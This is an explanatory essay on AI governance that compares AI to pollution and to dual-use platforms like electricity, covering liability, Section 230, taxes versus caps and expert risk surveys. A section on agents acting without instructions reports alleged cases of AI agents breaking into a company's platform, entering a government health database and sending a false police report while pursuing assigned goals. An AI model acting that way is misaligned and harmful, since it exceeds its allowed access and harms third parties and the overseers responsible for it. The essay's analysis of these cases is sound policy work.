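A regulator who tests sources one at a time won't protect anyone if each source looks harmless on its own. Environmental regulators therefore also decide how much of a pollutant a river can take in total and divide that amount among the factories along it. An AI equivalent might be a limit on the share of unlabelled machine-written posts on a platform, or a minimum share of scans that a hospital's doctors must read without AI.

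The *precautionary principle* allows regulators to set such limits before the science is settled, as they often must. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to start an activity to prove first that it is safe. These stronger versions are hard to apply to AI because delay can also do harm. A hospital that waits for proof that AI won't erode its doctors' skills may miss cancers that the AI would have found.

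In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) borrows more specific tools from EU environmental law. Smuha distinguishes harm to society from harm to individuals and groups. If police use a biased face-recognition system, the person they wrongly stop suffers an individual harm. People whom the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, but they usually can't sue, because they can't show an injury of their own.

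Environmental law often lets people act without showing that they have been harmed. Authorities in an EU country need an impact assessment before they approve a project likely to have significant environmental effects, and members of the public may comment on it whether or not the project threatens them personally. Smuha would have a public authority publish a similar assessment before it designs or buys an AI system to help decide, say, welfare claims. The assessment would cover the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the authority would invite comments. Anyone could ask for information about the system, or go to court if the authority skipped the assessment. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights for private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media platforms.

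Assessing one AI system can miss the combined harm of many, just as testing one factory can miss the combined pollution of many. Smuha criticized the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act on these grounds, because it judged the risk of each system in isolation. Kaminski argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation suits AI in many ways, but warns that it brings "policy baggage", meaning known problems from the fields where governments already use it.

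### Harm that nobody can trace

Someone who sues over an injury normally has to show that the defendant caused it. Smuha gives several reasons why people harmed by AI often can't do this, or don't try. They may not know that an AI system affected them, their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or they may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service. Even those determined to sue may struggle to show who caused the harm when many companies built parts of the system, many employees were involved in using it, and many organisations use similar ones.

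Suppose scams would cheat 1,000 people in a city each year without AI and 1,300 with it. AI accounts for 300 of the victims, but nobody knows which. The chance that any particular victim was cheated because of AI is 300/1,300, or about 23%. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so all 1,300 would lose their cases and AI companies would pay nothing. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the victims would still have to prove causation.

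American courts have sometimes relaxed the rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard claims from women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made it, and the daughters, who developed cancer or precancerous growths years later, couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed *market-share liability*. If the women sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each maker would owe damages in proportion to its share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills. A company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million loss. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused.

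Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because every company's pills were essentially the same. AI systems differ, so a careful developer with many customers could pay for the failures of a careless one with few. The daughters of women who took DES could also link their illness to the drug, whereas a scam victim often can't tell whether AI was involved. A court could deal with that by multiplying the two fractions, so that in the scam example a developer with 40% of the market would owe 40% of 23%, or about 9%, of each victim's loss. Courts rarely do this. The rule also lets a company escape liability by proving that the product wasn't its own. That part seems useful for AI, because it would give developers a reason to mark their systems' output so that others could recognise it.

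A clean-up fund can pay for repairs without establishing who harmed whom. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, financed largely by taxes on oil and chemical companies, to clean up toxic sites when the government can't find the polluter or the polluter can't pay. Those taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers covered much of the cost until Congress reinstated the taxes in 2021 and 2022. The closest proposals for AI are taxes whose revenue the law reserves for a particular purpose. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, through which technology companies would pay for support for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Faivre and Cen warn that unless the law reserves the money, the government can spend it on something unrelated. A fund could pay for retraining or fact-checking, but nobody knows how to restore public trust as reliably as contractors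 can remove contaminated soil.

### Measuring the surroundings

Measuring the smoke from each chimney doesn't show the combined effect of all of them, so someone also has to measure the air. Smuha proposes a public body for AI modelled on the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information about the state of the environment. Such a body could regularly sample news and social media for machine-written falsehoods, or test how well professionals work without their AI tools. It would have to start early to have a baseline for comparison. Budzyń and colleagues could detect the Polish doctors' decline only because the centres had records from before they used AI.

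Some pollution is nearly impossible to measure at its source. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman that economists still use to choose between taxes and limits on pollution, gives the example of an open-pit mine that leaks pollutants into the ground. It would be difficult or impossible to record how much leaks, but easy to check whether the mine has adopted a given anti-pollution technology. Similarly, regulators can't record how much falsehood a chatbot adds to public debate, but they can check whether its developer labels the output and limits how many accounts one customer can run.

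Monitoring also costs money. For the 2026 financial year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency. Faivre and Cen suggest paying for more oversight with a tax on AI and point out that fees from tobacco companies already help fund tobacco regulation.

### Taxes and caps

In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing pollution, and the idea of capping the total and letting companies trade permits dates from 1968. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that with perfect information the choice between a tax and a cap wouldn't matter, because a tax equal to the market price of the permits would give the same result as the cap.

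They differ when the regulator doesn't know what it will cost companies to cut pollution. Let *q* be the amount of *abatement*, meaning pollution prevented. The marginal cost of abatement is the cost of preventing one more unit, and it rises with slope *C''*. The marginal benefit has a negative slope, *B''*. The regulator aims for the *q* at which it expects marginal cost to equal marginal benefit. The actual marginal cost is the expected marginal cost plus α, a random amount with mean zero and variance σ².

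Under a cap, companies prevent the planned amount whatever it costs. Under a tax set at the expected marginal cost, they stop as soon as paying the tax is cheaper than preventing another unit. Abatement therefore differs from the plan by

*x* = −α / *C''*.

The tax changes the benefits by *B'x* + *B''x*²/2 compared with the cap, and the costs by (*C'* + α)*x* + *C''x*²/2, where *B'* and *C'* are the expected marginal benefit and cost at the planned amount. These are equal, so they cancel when the costs are subtracted from the benefits. Substituting for *x* and averaging over α gives the advantage of the tax:

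Δ = σ²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²).

A tax is better if Δ is positive and a cap is better if it is negative. Take σ² = 9 and *C''* = 3, so that a typical surprise of 3 in marginal cost changes abatement by one unit:

| Slope of marginal benefit | Calculation | Advantage of the tax | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B''* = −1 | 9 × (−1 + 3) / 18 | +1 | Tax |
| *B''* = −5 | 9 × (−5 + 3) / 18 | −1 | Cap |

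A tax lets companies cut pollution less when cutting it is unexpectedly expensive and more when it is cheap. This saves money, and the savings are worthwhile if each extra unit of pollution does about as much harm as the one before. If each extra unit does much more harm than the last, the savings aren't worth the risk of too much pollution.

Weitzman also shows that a tax does better when there are many independent sources. If ten companies in the second row had unrelated cost surprises, those surprises would mostly cancel out, and the tax's advantage would rise from −1 to +1.25. It would stay at −1 if their costs all moved together. AI developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably move together more than those of the thousands of businesses that use their models. These figures compare a tax with a separate quota for each company, but tradable permits, like a tax, would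 shift abatement to whoever can do it most cheaply.

### If the damage has a threshold

Weitzman gives the example of a river that is just becoming unfit for swimming. A little more pollution at that point does a lot of damage, so the marginal benefit curve is steep and a cap is better. Similarly, if Kasirzadeh is right that AI harms could reach a point where society suddenly becomes fragile, and regulators know roughly where that point is, they should cap the total safely below it.

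But they don't know where the threshold is, and that can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a collapse would cost $100 billion, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 50 units. Each unit that companies prevent then reduces the probability of collapse by 2 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion. The expected marginal benefit is the same for every unit, so *B''* is 0 and the advantage of the tax is 9 × 3 / 18 = +1.5. If researchers could narrow the range to 2 units, each unit within it would be worth $50 billion and the units outside it nothing, so a cap would make sense again. The formula assumes straight lines, so with a jump like this it only indicates which policy is favored, not by how much. A threshold is therefore a reason for a cap mainly when monitoring can locate it.

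The choice between a tax and a cap also depends on how quickly the harm accumulates. The 2018 paper notes that economists who study climate change strongly favour taxes over caps for a period of five or ten years, because the emissions of those years are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air. A gradual decline in skills or human influence might be similar. A temporary cap would be easier to defend before an election, because a flood of fakes in the last week could do most of the damage at once.

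Another reason to prefer a cap is that governments have almost no experience of taxing AI, and Weitzman found that a tax becomes less attractive when the regulator is unsure how strongly companies will respond to it. Kang (2026) considers a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which users cause it. The worst case for a tax is that the most harmful users are also the keenest, because they will pay it and carry on. A regulator who wants the best result in the worst case should therefore limit how much each user can consume. American law does this with pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, by limiting how much one person can buy in a month. If the regulator knows that the keenest users do less harm per unit, a uniform tax can be better. With AI text the worst case seems realistic, since spammers and propagandists want far more of it than ordinary users do. A limit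 on posts per account would hardly affect most people.

Governments can also combine the two instruments, for instance with a tax plus a ceiling on the total. Weitzman points out that the best combination can't do worse than either instrument alone, because a pure tax and a pure cap are special cases of a combination. A country also doesn't have to wait for a global agreement to choose between them. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when pollution crosses borders and the countries' uncertainties are independent, each country should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost curves.

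### No agreed unit

All of these calculations require a unit of pollution. Chin describes how chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, might destroy the ozone layer, and how governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Diplomats could write its limits in tonnes, adjusted for how much ozone each chemical destroys. Nobody can say how many units of lost trust a chatbot causes, so nobody can estimate *B''* for it.

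Governments would have to tax something they can measure instead. Faivre and Cen consider electricity, computing, revenue and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Each is a poor measure of harm. A tax on tokens would apply at the same rate to a lie and to an accurate medical summary. A tax on any kind of training might lead businesses to use off-the-shelf models rather than train them further for a particular job. Faivre and Cen add that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation, since a company could pay the tax and go on violating people's rights.

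Smuha accepts that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that researchers already break the rule of law down into more concrete elements and rate countries on them. Similar indexes would help a monitoring agency notice a decline. They would be much less useful for setting a tax, because they don't show whether AI caused the decline or how much it costs in money.

### Pollution that is also speech

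Unlike sulphur dioxide emissions, much of what people call information pollution is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that this protection covers even some deliberate lies, including a false claim to have won a medal. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A tax on AI-written text might fail for similar reasons. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

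The free-speech objection is practical as well as legal, because an official who can decide which statements count as pollution can also suppress criticism of the government. Rules that don't depend on a text's content, such as labels for machine-written posts or limits on automated accounts, are safer, though courts may still examine them. Impact assessments for the government's own AI systems raise hardly any free-speech problem, so they are among the easier measures to borrow from environmental law.

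### Users who harm themselves, and sudden disasters

Some AI harms are not clearly externalities. Chin classifies environmental damage from AI as external but gradual loss of control as internal, meaning that it mostly affects those involved. A writer who forgets how to write without AI has mainly harmed himself, and a tax to stop him would be closer to a tax on cigarettes than to one on factory smoke. But Chin's label seems too simple for loss of influence. People who never use AI could still lose their jobs or their political influence because others use it.

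The comparison is least useful for sudden harm from one system. Chin describes a sudden loss of control as caused by a single AI agent, whose actions lead fairly directly to the catastrophe. There is no accumulation to monitor, and measurements of the surroundings would come too late. A tax is also a weak safeguard, because a company that expects large profits can pay it and release the system anyway. Faivre and Cen accept that when a harm can't be reversed, as with a powerful model released without safeguards, policy has to target the developer rather than later use. A licence for the largest training runs would do that, but it wouldn't affect 1,000 publishers who use ordinary models.

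## AI compared to a dual-use platform

People who compare AI to electricity or the internet see little sense in licensing its development. They regard it as one general capability that millions of people use, nearly always harmlessly, and they think the harm depends on what a few users decide to do. Economists call this kind of invention a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Such technologies are nearly always dual-use. Electricity, for example, runs both hospital ventilators and counterfeiters' printing presses, but nobody would close a power station to stop counterfeiting.

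### Electricity, the internet and encryption

Governments set standards for wiring and appliances, but an electric utility doesn't ask what its customers plan to do with the power. Asking would do little good, because the utility can't supply electricity that runs legal printing presses but not a counterfeiter's. An AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests, so it has more influence over how people use its technology than a utility does.

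The American government was even less involved in running the internet. It paid for the early research, became one of the first customers, and then left the technical standards to private organisations. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks this may be about the best such a partnership can achieve, but points out some drawbacks. The engineers who write internet standards once refused a government request to make lawful access to communications easier. A different design for the system that looks up web addresses might also have made censorship harder. Vermeer relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what needs changing.

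The US government tried to restrict encryption, a dual-use technology. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, failed to stop public funding for this research. It then warned an engineers' association that a conference on cryptography would break the rules on arms exports. For about two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies generally couldn't sell strong encryption abroad unless they kept a spare key that officials could request, an arrangement called key escrow. Over the same period, banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption online. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the harm, and within a few years the government had lifted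 most of the controls.

According to Vermeer, the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, who probably worried the NSA most, could still get it. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Programmers also built a weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and researchers were still finding security flaws linked to it in 2023.

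This is a discouraging precedent for restricting AI models whose weights are already public, since anyone can copy them as easily as an encryption program. It is less relevant to the most powerful models. An encryption program runs on a home computer, but training a leading model takes a large data centre, which is why American export rules target chips.

### Marginal risk

Because people can misuse almost any general tool, those who favour this comparison ask how much harm AI adds to what existing tools already allow. The added harm is the *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. These are its main steps, with invented figures:

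1. Name the threat. "Cybercrime" is too vague to measure, so suppose the threat is criminals who use deceptive emails to break into small firms.
2. Establish what existing tools allow. Without AI, criminals send 10 million such emails a year and 1 in 10,000 works, which makes 1,000 break-ins.
3. Estimate what AI adds. With a language model, they send 20 million emails and 1.5 in 10,000 work. That makes 3,000 break-ins, or 2,000 more.
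4. Count the defences. Email filters built on the same model stop 60% of these attacks, so 1,200 succeed.

AI has then added 200 break-ins a year. If each costs $50,000, the marginal risk is $10 million.

The estimate of AI's damage depends heavily on whether the analyst credits AI with the improved defences. If firms could have bought equally good filters without the language model, the filters would have cut the original 1,000 break-ins to 400. AI would then be responsible for 800 extra break-ins and $40 million of damage. A developer who wants a low figure will tend to credit AI with every improvement in security since its release.

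The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds less than 10% to the risk from models already available. If each new model adds 5%, they all pass, but after fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled. A baseline fixed at a particular date would avoid this.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of openly released models. Readers can easily mistake that conclusion for a finding that the risk is small.

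### Precaution for particular uses

If the danger depends on the use, the precautions should too. A hospital might use the same model to summarise emails and recommend drug doses. A medical regulator would want evidence that the doses were safe but would have no interest in the emails, and the developer wouldn't need permission to train the model.

California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in 2026, regulates one use of AI, but a case that relies on it shows how hard it is to sort a general tool by use. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. She came across Gemini in Google search on a school laptop, not in an app sold as a companion. Google may well argue that a search tool isn't a companion, even if a child used it as one.

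Rules for separate sectors can also duplicate work. If a model has a fault that affects medicine, banking and education, three regulators may each have to discover it, even though the developer could fix it once for all three sectors.

### Liability for users and intermediaries

People who accept this comparison usually want to hold the user liable first when something goes wrong. OpenAI takes a similar position in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information.

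Copyright law has a rule for tools with good and bad uses. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied television programmes. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. Nearly every AI model would pass a test like that. But the test doesn't depend on how bad the harmful uses are, and this omission is more acceptable for home taping than for weapons. Courts also don't have to apply a copyright rule to physical injuries.

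Sony also couldn't see what customers did with their recorders. An AI company usually runs the model on its own computers and can record every conversation, so Napster, a music-sharing service, may be a closer precedent. In 2001 a federal appeals court found Napster probably liable for its users' copying, partly because Napster knew of specific infringing files on its system and failed to block them.

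Internet companies can also rely on Section 230 when people sue over what users post. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the protection covers only information that "another" provider supplies, so whether it covers a chatbot's output depends on whose speech that output is. A commentary in the Daily Journal argues that if a chatbot makes up an accusation, nobody else can have supplied it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, also thinks chatbots fall outside it, as Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. But a lawyer told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the protection as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny it to AI companies, but another senator's objection blocked the bill.

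The rulings so far depend largely on what the AI did. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reports that a federal court in California let a platform keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but found that the protection might not cover AI that rewrites or improves advertisements. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed, at least for now, a suit over scam apps that other companies had put in Google's app store. But in July 2026 Google failed to get a case over its own AI's false statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

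Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does cover. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction continue without deciding whether Section 230 bars them (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026). The court treated the law as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* (2026) that the law's main benefit was to get rid of bad cases early. An AI company that eventually won under Section 230 might still have to pay for years of litigation.

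### Whether a chatbot is a product or a service

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these arguments by suing over a chatbot's design instead of its words. The maker can be strictly liable for a defect if the chatbot is a product, but the plaintiff usually has to prove negligence if it is a service. Some people consider American product law "highly punitive" (George Mason University slides, 2026). In many states, though, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which narrows the difference between strict liability and negligence. Courts then weigh risks against costs, much as Learned Hand did in judging negligence.

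The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case in which a judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app and killed himself. The company argued that software is a service. In May 2025 the judge let the product claims go ahead, treating the app as a product because the alleged harm came from defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the app was defective. The ruling also didn't address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

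No American appeals court seems to have decided the question by early December 2026. In February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still litigating there on December 1. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling was about a parallel state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI argues in the Florida shooting suits that ChatGPT isn't a product. Google made a similar argument about chatbots' "dynamic outputs" in May, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported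 In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

Some plaintiffs prefer to call ChatGPT a service. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 because someone had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green, Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, which would make OpenAI answerable much as a professional is.

Comparing AI to electricity doesn't rule out holding the developer liable. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), a California appeal court held that electricity is a product once it reaches the customer's home, and that the utility could be strictly liable for a dangerous surge. However, the surge was the utility's fault and had nothing to do with what the customer had plugged in.

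Plaintiffs in recent cases against Meta, the owner of Instagram, similarly separate a platform's design from the posts on it. In one case, a jury awarded $6 million in March 2026, half of it in punitive damages, and Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that plaintiffs will use the same strategy against OpenAI. The strategy may be harder to use against a chatbot because its harmful design often shows up only in its words, whereas jurors can judge a feed that scrolls forever without considering what the posts say.

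### Customer checks and usage records

Regulators who focus on how AI is used need to know who uses it and for what. Banks check their customers' identities, and an AI company could do the same before it gives anyone access to a sensitive capability. It could also keep records of use, search them for signs of misuse, and report serious incidents. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it privately escapes all these measures.

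Searching the records for serious misuse produces many false alarms because such misuse is rare. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot each week and 1,000 of them involve planning violence. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would find 990 real cases and about 1 million false ones. Only about one flagged conversation in a thousand would be dangerous. The company could review the flagged conversations more closely, but it couldn't sensibly send them all to the police. Users would also have good reason to worry about privacy, as they did about key escrow.

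Liability law could discourage companies from monitoring how their products are used. In an earlier filing over the Florida shooting, OpenAI said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If not knowing is a good defence, a company that searches its records gives up some of its protection. A law requiring reasonable monitoring would remove this problem, because a company would be at fault for failing to monitor.

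### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this comparison in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that a new method transforms the economy only after it becomes a useful product, people adopt the product, and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules slow adoption further. Regulators should therefore have time to learn from small failures.

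In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a shop or a scammer. They would put most defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters and bank security, which also work against criminals who don't use AI. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, because that concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few companies' security. They recommend resilience instead. People who treat AI as a natural hazard recommend much the same because they think nobody can control it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow enough for society to adapt.

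Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that, among other things, many professionals started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one, and rapid progress in model capabilities doesn't refute their claim that adoption is slow. But an AI that speeds up research inside its developer's laboratory doesn't need to be adopted anywhere else, and a criminal doesn't have to reorganise an industry to misuse one. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies much better to unemployment than to misuse or loss of control.

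Makrehchi accepts that most current uses fit the pattern of earlier computing, but suggests five ways to notice if AI stops fitting it:

- simple trends no longer predict how well models perform;
- systems improve their own training without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress;
- AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, when they need years to adapt.

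A government could use these as triggers for stricter rules, but it would first have to quantify them. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also published a list of points of agreement with some of their critics. One was that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether and when that will happen.

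### Agents that act without instructions

Comparing AI to electricity or the internet assumes that a person chooses the harmful use. AI agents sometimes make that choice themselves, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's platform. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits brought against five AI companies, alleges several more cases, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government health database and another in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are still allegations, but the suit is against the developers and does not attribute the harm to any user.

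American courts have begun to consider who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law*, reports a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not an agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Identifying that person is the hard part. Masnick doubts that the agents in the recent incidents went rogue, since they were using whatever means worked to pursue the goals they had been given.

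A rule that makes users pay for harm is sensible when an agent causes harm during its developer's own tests, because the developer is also the user. It works less well when a customer asks for a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's computers. The customer didn't want a break-in, and the developer didn't know about the flight. Because the hacking law generally requires intent, perhaps neither of them broke it. A court could hold the developer negligent for selling an agent that does such things, but that would depend mainly on how the developer built and tested the agent.

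The other conclusions have similar problems. Rules for medicine or banking don't apply to an agent that escapes from a test before it has any customers. Identity checks don't help when the customer is honest, though records of what the agent did would still be useful.

### Rare misuse with very large losses

Even when nearly all uses are harmless, one bad use can outweigh them. Suppose a model can help design viruses, and this is worth $1,000 a year to each of 100,000 biologists, or $100 million in total. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone causes an epidemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, ten times the benefit. Now suppose the developer checks its customers, which preserves 90% of the benefit and removes 95% of the risk:

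| Who may use the capability | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | $100 million | $1 billion | −$900 million |
| Checked biologists | $90 million | $50 million | +$40 million |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Customer checks are narrowly the best option here. If they removed 90% of the risk instead of 95%, the expected loss would be $100 million and the developer should withdraw the capability. If the developer had published the weights, checks would be impossible. Making the user liable would achieve very little in any of these cases, because nobody who caused such an epidemic could pay for the damage.

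For AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be a better model than the internet. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them with restrictions after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite his country's rules. Other researchers had known about it and hadn't stopped him. A voluntary norm for AI could likewise fail if a single developer released a dangerous model.

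### Disclaimers and the responsibility of developers

Critics complain that blaming users lets developers escape responsibility. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, compare blaming users to climate campaigns that focus on personal habits. They cite research in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, while OpenAI responds to such errors with a short notice that users should check important information. In another example, from the newsletter scenarica, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT was never meant to replace a healthcare provider and that the terms of service warn against relying on it alone.

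Public officials don't seem to find this argument persuasive. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day, and many of their claims echo earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Maitra and colleagues don't want to excuse individual misuse, and they accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases a chatbot had invented. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the *cheapest cost avoider*, which places a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, helps to separate these cases from ones where the developer should be responsible. If 20 million people would each have to spend $2 worth of time a year checking a chatbot's medical answers, the total would be $40 million. If the developer could prevent the same errors with $5 million of testing, it should do so, and a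 disclaimer would only move the work to people who do it less efficiently. A lawyer, however, can check a citation in a few minutes, and the developer usually can't know that the text is going to a judge.

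## What expert surveys say about the four comparisons

Comparing AI to an earthquake, a bomb, exhaust fumes or the electricity grid implies a prediction about how AI will do harm. Surveys can show which of these predictions experts reject, but not which one is right.

| Comparison | Does the danger depend on human choices? | Intent or accident? | Sudden or gradual? | Like past general-purpose technologies? |
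|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | The damage does, but the hazard doesn't | Nobody intends it | Mostly sudden | No prediction |
| Weapon | Yes, on who builds and obtains it | Mostly intent | Sudden | No |
| Pollutant | Yes, on how much everyone uses it | Unintended side effect | Gradual | Possibly |
| Dual-use platform | Yes, mainly on what users do | Intent, by a few users | Many separate incidents | Yes |

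No published survey seems to have asked experts to choose among these four comparisons. Researchers have asked about probabilities, causes and responsibility instead, so connecting the answers to a comparison takes some interpretation.

### Whether the danger depends on human choices

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

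The panel's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it included a question about a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate answers for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

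| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

These forecasts contradict the natural-hazard comparison's assumption that the hazard is fixed. How capable AI becomes depends partly on what companies spend and what governments allow. Suppose a government could reduce the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40%, and that progress would otherwise be slow. If we treat the medians as one person's forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 falls from

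0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%.

But the forecasts don't show that slowing AI down on purpose would have this effect. They compare two kinds of future, and progress might be slow because of technical obstacles rather than a deliberate choice.

The forecasters' reasons also give some support for preparing for AI as one would for an earthquake. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the disaster formula, having less time to adapt partly counts as greater vulnerability. The forecasts are therefore evidence against treating the hazard as fixed, but not against building resilience.

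A second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked more directly about what people might do. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years, first if organisations and governments carried on as before, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

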